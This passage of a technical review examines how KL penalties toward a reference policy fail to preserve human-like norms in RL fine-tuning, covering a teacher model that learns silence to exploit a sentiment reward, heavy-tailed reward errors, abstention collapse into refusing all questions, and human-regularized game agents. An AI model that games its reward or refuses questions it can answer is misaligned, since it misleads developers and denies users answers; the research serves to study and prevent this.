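The paper's comparison to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets, supports the general point that new situations keep arising. It gives less support to the proof's example, since a trained network would probably treat step 10^9 like the steps around it. How quickly more data helps real models is an empirical question, and it depends on which differences between situations change the model's predictions.

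### A teacher who stops answering

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model from Mistral. The base model played the student in a written conversation and also served as the reference policy for the teacher, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

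Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty but could not find a setting that worked. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a β large enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software then subtracted the chosen token's log-ratio from the budget. The total budget rose from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

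They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others, so the 10-nat results cover only policies that had learned to exploit the reward.

The trained teachers came to give empty replies. Silence from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so an exchange of empty turns collects that reward repeatedly. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher could keep its replies empty and also switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of its budget to make them more likely. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript consisted largely of empty turns, the base model also predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

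Answering someone who has just spoken is an imitated norm that the reward did not require. The 10-nat budget, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues set, did not reliably preserve that norm here.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

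GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points. The verdicts come from a single automated judge, but the change is clear from the transcripts alone.

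The experiment leaves one step of the argument untested. The theorem relies on near-maximal reward having a short description, which makes the reward-seeking policy simple. Silence is also simple, and probably optimal for this reward, but Cohen and colleagues point out that its optimality is not what makes it simple. They say the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak for the results to directly validate the theory. They do claim to have shown that reinforcement learning can shift an imitator toward simple behavior while keeping the KL divergence low.

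The claim that the silent teacher is far from human conduct is partly a guess. The paper argues that a teacher who repeatedly says nothing must appear in fewer than one in 22,000 (about e^10) of the conversations in the base model's training data. The policy would then be more than 10 nats from the data, although it is at most 10 nats from the base model. The paper does not check this frequency in the data. The inference also requires the pattern to appear in nearly all of the policy's conversations. If it appeared in half of them, a frequency of one in 22,000 in the data would guarantee a divergence of only 4.3 nats.

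### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy that errs toward giving actions too little probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had introduced it as an imitator that acts alone when its hypotheses agree and otherwise asks the demonstrator.

This pessimistic imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns. Suppose it keeps two hypotheses. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3, and in the remaining 30% of cases it asks the demonstrator to choose.

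As long as the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, such an imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so when the imitator is the reference policy, the KL budget also limits the distance from the demonstrator. An act the demonstrator never commits has zero probability under both, which protects a rule-like disposition however much reward an exception would earn. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

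Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, about 4% of the cases that called for a recommendation, and no client left over a bad choice.

In the simulation, the correct hypothesis was on the list and α was small enough to keep it there. Real applications may not meet these conditions. Setting α requires an estimate of the correct hypothesis's starting weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general method for estimating it. Their proven limit on requests for help is also very loose. It bounds the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking, and for the travel agent it is about 10^50 if all hypotheses start with equal weight.

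Cohen presented the work in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), where the main issue was the number of requests. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a worst case in which wrong hypotheses fail one at a time, so the imitator may need about as many requests as there are hypotheses. Cohen accepted that this was possible but thought it far-fetched, because ordinary observations would eliminate many hypotheses at once. Christiano replied that a correct hypothesis might take 100 bits more to describe than a harmful rival. If requests grow in proportion to the number of rivals, the imitator could then need about 2^100 requests. He also doubted that the method suits neural networks, since an efficient learner probably runs one hypothesis most of the time. Vanessa Kosoy thought that efficient learners could probably consider several,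 for instance by training a population of networks from different random starting points.

No one has trained a leading language model this way. Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open problem, and they concede that someone must be available to answer the requests. They also accept that staying near human conduct could limit a system meant to exceed human ability. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter's main complaint was that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behavior to it too. A cure for malaria was offered as a counterexample, since people could recognize and reward it even if no one would have thought of the steps that led to it.

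Another approach is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes one fine-tuned to give low estimates where it might be wrong. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than policies trained without one under the ordinary reward model, but worse under the pessimistic one. A pessimistic reward model may therefore make the penalty unnecessary as a guard against reward errors, but nothing makes it favor a norm that it doesn't measure.

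### References that are too confident

In a new situation, an ideal Bayesian imitator keeps too many possibilities open, while a trained network can fail in the opposite way by settling on a single guess. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this second failure in simulated robots.

In one set of tests, the reference policies were neural networks that imitated expert movements. For each state, each network predicted an average action and a variance around it. The variance should grow in states far from the demonstrations, where the network has little evidence, but in these tests it shrank toward zero.

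For policies of this kind, the KL divergence includes the squared difference between the two average actions, divided by twice the reference's variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The penalty is then strongest in unfamiliar states, where it keeps the policy close to the reference's worst guesses.

To check that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose average actions achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only its variance. Smaller variances slowed or prevented learning. In a harder task, where a simulated hand had to open a door, they gave every reference the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and took the variances from different models. Policies trained with neural-network variances succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. Success rose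 to nearly 100% when the variances came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

One of the neural variances that failed came from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately so that their disagreement indicates uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible first approximation to the pessimistic imitator, though they hesitate to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible. If the ensemble's members shared the same confident mistake, the imitator would not ask for help. But the tested ensemble did not always fail; with 15 demonstrations of a running task, it performed competitively with the Gaussian process.

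Gaussian processes are probably not a practical remedy for language models. Evaluating one takes time proportional to the square of the number of training points, and with 15,000 points it made each round of training almost four times as long. The variance formula also doesn't apply to language models, because they choose among discrete tokens. The underlying problem could still arise in a language model if the reference gives nearly all of its probability to one continuation in a new context. The penalty would then hold the policy to that continuation, whether or not a person would have chosen it.

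### How much an idealized theorem implies for real models

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so the theorem does not apply directly to any existing reference policy. The central step of its proof depends on an imitator that assigns some probability to every program, including programs that behave like a person until some event and then pursue reward. A neural network has one set of parameters and is not guaranteed to assign such behavior the probability the proof requires.

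The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator. If the divergence were 69 nats, the imitator would produce the new conduct about once in 10^30 attempts. Reinforcement learning from sampled responses would not find it by chance, and would have to reach it through smaller rewarded steps or the agent's own planning.

Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about increasingly careful systems. They also cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. This argument is a reason for caution about more capable imitators, but it is weaker evidence about present ones. The two-line example doesn't depend on this argument, because it applies to any imitator that gives some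 probability to an act its demonstrator never commits.

*World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robot decision-making, reaches a related conclusion without Solomonoff induction. It proves that if the expert's correct action in each of a finite set of situations is independent of all the others, an imitator can only guess in situations it has not seen, and its error there stays constant. Human conduct is much more regular than that, so the proof describes a worst case. In practice, an imitator's performance depends on whether it learns the regularities that matter.

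Safety rules may be among the harder patterns to learn. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate a teacher who performs the same tasks but ignores safety. The experiments cover a simple control problem, a simulated quadcopter and a LLaMA-3.2 language model doing customer-relations work. In all three, agents learned the training tasks about equally easily from either teacher, but generalizing the safe teacher's behavior to new tasks was considerably harder. A reference policy trained on careful demonstrations may therefore fail to act carefully in a new task even before reinforcement learning begins.

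In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter, who both helped develop the theorem, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would threaten human extinction. Their position is compatible with the theorem, in which the danger comes from the reward optimization added to imitation.

The penalty may also fail to constrain behavior in situations familiar to the reference if they never come up during reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) approximates the KL divergence for a small parameter change u as ½ × uᵀFu, where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's responses to the training prompts. A change that hardly affects those responses adds almost nothing to the penalty, however much it alters responses to other prompts.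 The training prompts in that work included safety instructions that were absent from ordinary chat, so the small divergences logged during training did not limit how much more often the model could give unsafe answers in ordinary chat.

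## Large reward errors and all-or-nothing choices

The penalty can also stop restraining a policy on prompts that training covers, even if the reference copies people accurately. If the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount, the policy can gain reward while hardly departing from its reference. And when a yes-or-no choice has become nearly certain, the penalty barely pushes the policy back toward its reference, even if the policy is far from it.

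### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward that training maximizes as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Whether a KL penalty can handle the error depends on how often X takes extreme values.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) must tend to infinity for every s > 0. A distribution without this property is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while the lognormal and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed, as are financial returns.

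The definition is closely related to the break-even point for rare acts, which lies at a reward advantage of about β × ln(1/p). If the act is giving a response that scores above x, p is the reference policy's probability of doing so. When the reward has a normal tail, ln(1/p) grows roughly with the square of x, so the break-even point eventually exceeds the reward. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than x, so some responses score high enough to pass the break-even point however large β is.

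### A large reward at almost no divergence

The proof by Kwa and colleagues constructs the offending policy directly. Pick a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale everything else down in proportion. Those responses each earn more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

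The table gives the divergence for c = 10 and three kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Heavy tail, P = 1/t³ | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats | 500,000 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats | 50 million nats |

With a normal tail, shifting the whole distribution gains 10 units with less divergence than favoring only rare, high-reward responses, but it still takes 50 nats. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed for the same gain falls toward zero as the favored responses become rarer and more extreme. Therefore, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, however high a reward and however small a positive divergence we choose, some policy has a higher average reward and a lower divergence.

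The result carries over to language models because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value V is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the average V close to that of the reference policy. The proxy reward U can then grow without limit while the responses get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

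The policy in the last row of the table behaves like its reference in all but about one response in a million. Most imitated norms would survive that, but a rule-like disposition would not if the extreme reward comes from breaking it.

Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to increase together, which may also raise the true value. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence, or a β that a controller adjusts to keep the divergence near a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average reward is large, making the exploits more extreme raises it more than keeping the ordinary responses good.

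### Where the penalty does work

If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain in average reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β falls. Under these conditions, optimizing an imperfect reward still produces better responses.

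Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with a value between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to 0, where it started, even though every error is light-tailed and the errors average to zero at every level of quality.

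Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They could not observe the errors directly, so they looked at the rewards, which would normally be heavy-tailed if the errors were. A reward on texts of limited length cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because the number of texts is finite, but its distribution can resemble a heavy-tailed one over a wide range. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail. The other scores looked approximately normal.

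Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

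Next they added a heavy tail on purpose by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". During training, a controller adjusted β toward a target divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this. But clipping can be harmful in other settings, because a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about very large gains and losses.

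Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the reward as it is and replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α:

1/(α − 1) × ln(average over the policy's responses of [policy(y)/reference(y)]^(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to the responses whose probability has risen most. As α goes to infinity, only the largest probability ratio counts, and a quantilizer caps that same ratio. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, the divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 20.7 nats while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. They also report that higher-order divergences restrained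 extreme rewards better than KL did, both with artificial heavy tails and when they used particular tokens to attack the reward.

### Answering or abstaining

Even a reward that measures exactly what the developer wants can lead to trouble when the policy must choose between two options. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, study a scoring rule that is meant to stop models from guessing. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

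m = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.5, a model should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right.

Let a be the probability that the policy answers, and let v = ln[a/(1 − a)] be the log-odds of answering, which training adjusts. Let a₀ and v₀ be their values for the reference policy. The average reward is a × m. A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so the slope of the average reward with respect to v is a(1 − a) × m.

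The KL divergence of this two-way choice is

a × ln(a/a₀) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − a₀)]

Its slope with respect to a is v − v₀, so its slope with respect to v is a(1 − a) × (v − v₀). Together, reward and penalty move v at a rate proportional to

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The term in brackets determines where the policy would eventually settle, and the factor in front determines how fast it moves. That factor is 0.25 when the two options are equally likely and almost zero when either is nearly certain. It multiplies both the reward and penalty terms.

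Suppose that the reference answers 88% of the time, answering loses 0.3 points on average, and β is 0.01.

| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.075 | +0.0050 |
| 0.01 | −0.0030 | +0.00065 |
| 0.0001 | −0.000030 | +0.000011 |
| 0.000001 | −0.00000030 | +0.00000016 |

The KL penalty's pull weakens because the penalty averages log-ratios over the policy's own responses, and few of those are answers if the policy rarely answers. An entropy bonus weakens for the same reason.

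The total penalty isn't large either. Refusing every question gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats, when the reference answers 88% of the time, and 6.9 nats when it answers 99.9% of the time. In a model that Che and colleagues calibrated to public benchmark scores, refusing everything beats staying at the reference whenever β is below 0.116 in the first case or 0.041 in the second. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range for β.

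### How refusal spreads

For a question the model usually gets wrong, abstaining is the right decision. If every question had its own log-odds, training with a small β would reach the right decision on nearly all of them. According to the analysis, the model collapses into refusing everything only under three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn a limited confidence signal into the decision to answer, so a change made for one question affects the others.
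- Abstaining is a discrete action that the model chooses during training.

The hard questions lower the shared log-odds of answering, so the model becomes less likely to answer the easy ones too. Once answers are rare, the reward for answering easy questions is also multiplied by the tiny factor a(1 − a) and can't reverse the drop.

During the collapse, the average training reward is negative but approaches zero, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/time, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement. In theory the collapse is temporary, because the shared parameters slowly shift toward answering where doing so increases reward, but the time to escape grows exponentially with the size of the shift required.

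Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, makes this worse. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the answer's normalized score is √(G − 1) when correct and −√(G − 1) when wrong, whatever λ is. A designed penalty of 4.5 then acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%. If all the responses abstain, they have the same reward and the group has no effect on the reward gradient. When the model answers one time in 1,000, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight.

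### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model, on short factual questions. For 80% of the questions, the model's accuracy was between 15% and 35%, and for the rest it was at least 90%. The first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, and refusing ended the response. The accuracy threshold for answering was 82%, so the ideal policy would answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones.

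In all three runs, which used different random seeds, the model's median probability of answering on 500 easy held-out questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost its knowledge.

In a paired control for each run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty and the same random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three controls. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL penalty's gradient on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10^−10. The reward gradient in a control run was 108 at the same step. They do not give the value of β for these runs, so the results do not show how strong a penalty would have prevented the collapse.

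One run with the 7-billion-parameter version started from a more cautious model. When allowed to abstain, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. The run also collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered. The matching control rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

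Part of the theory assumes that separate parameters produce the content of answers and refusals. The researchers acknowledge that this part doesn't cover a generic Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, because it uses the same parameters for both. The Qwen models still collapsed, although they are ordinary Transformers. But the evidence comes from one model family, a question mix built to satisfy the first condition, and refusals that consist of a single marker. Nobody has tested the mechanism on refusals in free-form text.

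Reports from other training runs are mixed. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under scores of 1, 0 and −1, in which early abstentions become so common that learning stops. Che and colleagues report that *TIAR* (2026) reduced false answers without runaway refusal, and suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to be worthwhile on average. *TIAR* also adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question, from 1 when every attempted answer is wrong to −1 when every one is right.

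### A repair outside the penalty

Che and colleagues do not recommend a larger β. They have the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

After training, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The slope of the average score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the true accuracy, so the slope is zero only when c equals q. The slope has no factor of a(1 − a) because the model never chooses whether to answer.

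The weight α must exceed 1. Without the first term, a model with accurate confidence would score 1 − q + q² on average, which is lowest at q = 0.5. On questions it gets right less than half the time, it could then raise its score by becoming less accurate and lowering its reported confidence to match.

With this score, the 1.5B model answered 78% to 81% of the easy questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single 7B run, the model ended up answering 98%, with 94% accuracy. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

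The repair makes abstention a fixed rule in software, much like the filter that discards any text containing a curse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends changing the objective, but for policies that collapse onto one of several rewarded outcomes. It attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, a pressure that a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it.

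### Which direction protects a rule

Che and colleagues show that penalizing KL(reference‖policy) would stop the probability of answering from falling toward zero. They call this the "reverse" KL, while other work, including *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), calls it the forward KL. As in the French example, this divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the reference sometimes does.

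For the choice between answering and abstaining, the slope of the forward divergence with respect to v is a − a₀, without the factor a(1 − a). In the example with β = 0.01, when the probability of answering is one in a million, the forward divergence's pull is 0.0088, about 30,000 times as strong as the reward's push. The two balance at an answer rate of about 3%, compared with less than one in a trillion under the usual penalty. That is far below the reference's 88%, but the model still answers often enough for the reward to reinforce answering on easy questions.

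The forward direction is less suited to a prohibition. Suppose the reference refuses a request 99.9% of the time and β is 0.05. The table uses the closed-form optimum for the usual penalty and the forward optimum that *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives.

| Extra reward for complying | Refusals left, usual penalty | Refusals left, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 50% |
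| 0.2 | 94.8% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.0002% | 5% |

Under the forward penalty, the model still refuses some of the time, and later training with a better reward can reinforce those refusals. But neither penalty keeps the refusal rate near 100% once breaking the rule earns a high reward.

Lambert presents an argument that seems to favor the reverse direction, but it measures the forward KL from a new task's data rather than from the reference. In the argument, a policy has one cluster of behavior for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from the new data, so the policy spreads to cover those data and takes probability from the old cluster. Reinforcement learning can move the new cluster toward high reward and leave the old one alone. When the forward KL is measured from the reference instead, it pulls the policy back toward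 its old behavior. The argument also assumes that training can move one cluster without disturbing the other, but training the Qwen models on hard questions suppressed their answers to easy ones.

Reverse KL penalties have performed better than forward ones in direct comparisons. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small Qwen3 model did better at mathematics with a reverse penalty toward the reference than with a forward one, probably because the forward penalty kept its choices too random. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that a forward penalty made training steadier but lowered final performance. That penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the policy, so the result is weaker evidence about a frozen reference. Both papers compared performance on the trained task, and a policy can improve at that task while losing a norm that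 the task does not reward.

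## Experiments in games, where human conventions can be measured

In games, researchers can measure both how well a policy performs and how closely it matches human play. The rules determine the score, and archives of human games show what people did in the same positions. Researchers usually measure the match by prediction accuracy, the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the human player made.

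An agent may also need human norms to win. In chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can become strong against anyone through self-play, which means training against copies of itself. But in games that involve cooperation, many conventions work equally well if everyone follows the same one, and copies of an agent can settle on a convention that no person uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Agents that developed a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

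Some well-known game-playing systems used a KL term toward human play for reasons other than making the system resemble people. AlphaStar, which reached expert level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, started from policies that imitated people and was penalized for departing from those policies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) says the penalty was meant to aid exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. OpenAI's Video PreTraining, an agent for the game Minecraft, also had a KL term toward its imitation policy during reinforcement learning. Jacob and colleagues instead treated resemblance to people as a goal in its own right.

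### Chess and Go

Imitation alone tends to produce a weak player. Maia is a set of neural networks that imitate online chess players of particular ratings, each trained on roughly 10 million games. The strongest version imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, but plays clearly below their level except in very fast games.

Jacob and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and estimates the value of each move. At each step the search explores the move with the highest total of

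estimated value + c × imitation probability × √(visits to all moves) / (visits to this move + 1)

The final policy chooses moves in proportion to their visit counts, so moves that people often play have an advantage. An earlier proof showed that this procedure approximately maximizes expected value minus a forward KL penalty toward the imitation policy. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of human moves predicted correctly, with a standard error of about 0.1.

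| Players predicted | Imitation alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search with a moderate penalty predicted human moves slightly better than imitation did, but when the penalty was too weak, it was less accurate than imitation. Search also made the policy much stronger, and some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation network while still predicting human moves better. The penalty that gave the best predictions was weaker for stronger chess players, probably because they plan further ahead.

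People play these games to win, so the reward largely agrees with how they play. Some of the changes that training for reward makes to the imitation network therefore correct mistakes that people would have avoided. This setting is favorable for the KL penalty because optimizing for reward also brings the policy closer to human play.

### piKL and Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so success almost always requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

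Ordinary tree search is unsound when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues devised an algorithm called piKL. On each turn it works as follows:

1. A network that imitates human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, an action being a full set of orders for that player's units.
2. The algorithm draws an action for every player, and a second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player would do from the resulting position.
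3. For each action a player could have chosen, the algorithm averages the estimated value against the other players' choices so far.
4. It updates each player's policy, and repeats from step 2.
5. The agent plays according to its average policy over all the repetitions.

As the repetitions accumulate, the update in step 4 approaches

policy(action) ∝ imitation(action) × exp(average value(action)/λ)

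This is the closed-form optimum for a reward with a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. Here, however, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and their policies are changing in the same way.

Under the break-even formula, an action that people choose once in 1,000 times needs an advantage of 0.69 at λ = 0.1 to become as likely as all the others combined, but only 0.007 at λ = 0.001. For scale, a player's score is a share of the game between 0 and 1, and seven equal players would average 0.14 each. Jacob and colleagues also prove that the policy's total divergence from imitation is at most the maximum reward divided by λ. With rewards of at most 1, that limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001, so the guarantee is very loose at the weaker setting.

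The experiments measured prediction accuracy on 226 human games and playing strength across 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Search without a penalty scored well but predicted human orders poorly, even though it chose from the same list of plausible human actions, so limiting its options was not enough to make it choose as people would.

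The weak penalty probably raised the score because it gave the search a better model of the other players. Search without a penalty is based on the assumption that everyone will play an equilibrium, but opponents who imitate people do not. Two earlier agents that learned by self-play without a penalty predicted human orders even less accurately. DORA, which used no human data, was right 29.1% of the time, and a related agent that started from a human imitation policy was right 37.8%.

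### A tournament with human players

Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into training. Their version, DiL-piKL, draws λ at random at each repetition instead of fixing it, so it models a population in which some players stay close to common human practice and others focus more on score. They used it to choose moves during self-play, kept the human imitation policy frozen throughout, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus.

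In the tournament, Diplodocus modeled each player's λ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. On the first turn, it instead used a larger range of values and chose its own moves with λ = 0.01, which made its openings more varied and more human. After that, it chose its moves with λ = 0.0001.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength, and covers the 43 humans and agents who played at least five games.

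| Agent | Human play in its training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty toward human play, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty toward human play, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Opponents imitated people, but the agent had no penalty | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus outperforms the best people or BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than intended. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these uncertainties. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where it did not have to predict how partners would act.

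Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. They described DORA as an agent that picked fights with too many neighbors and cooperated badly. One noticed that it kept playing as if another player would not attack, without allowing for human vindictiveness. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was very strong, but the third thought it was very weak.

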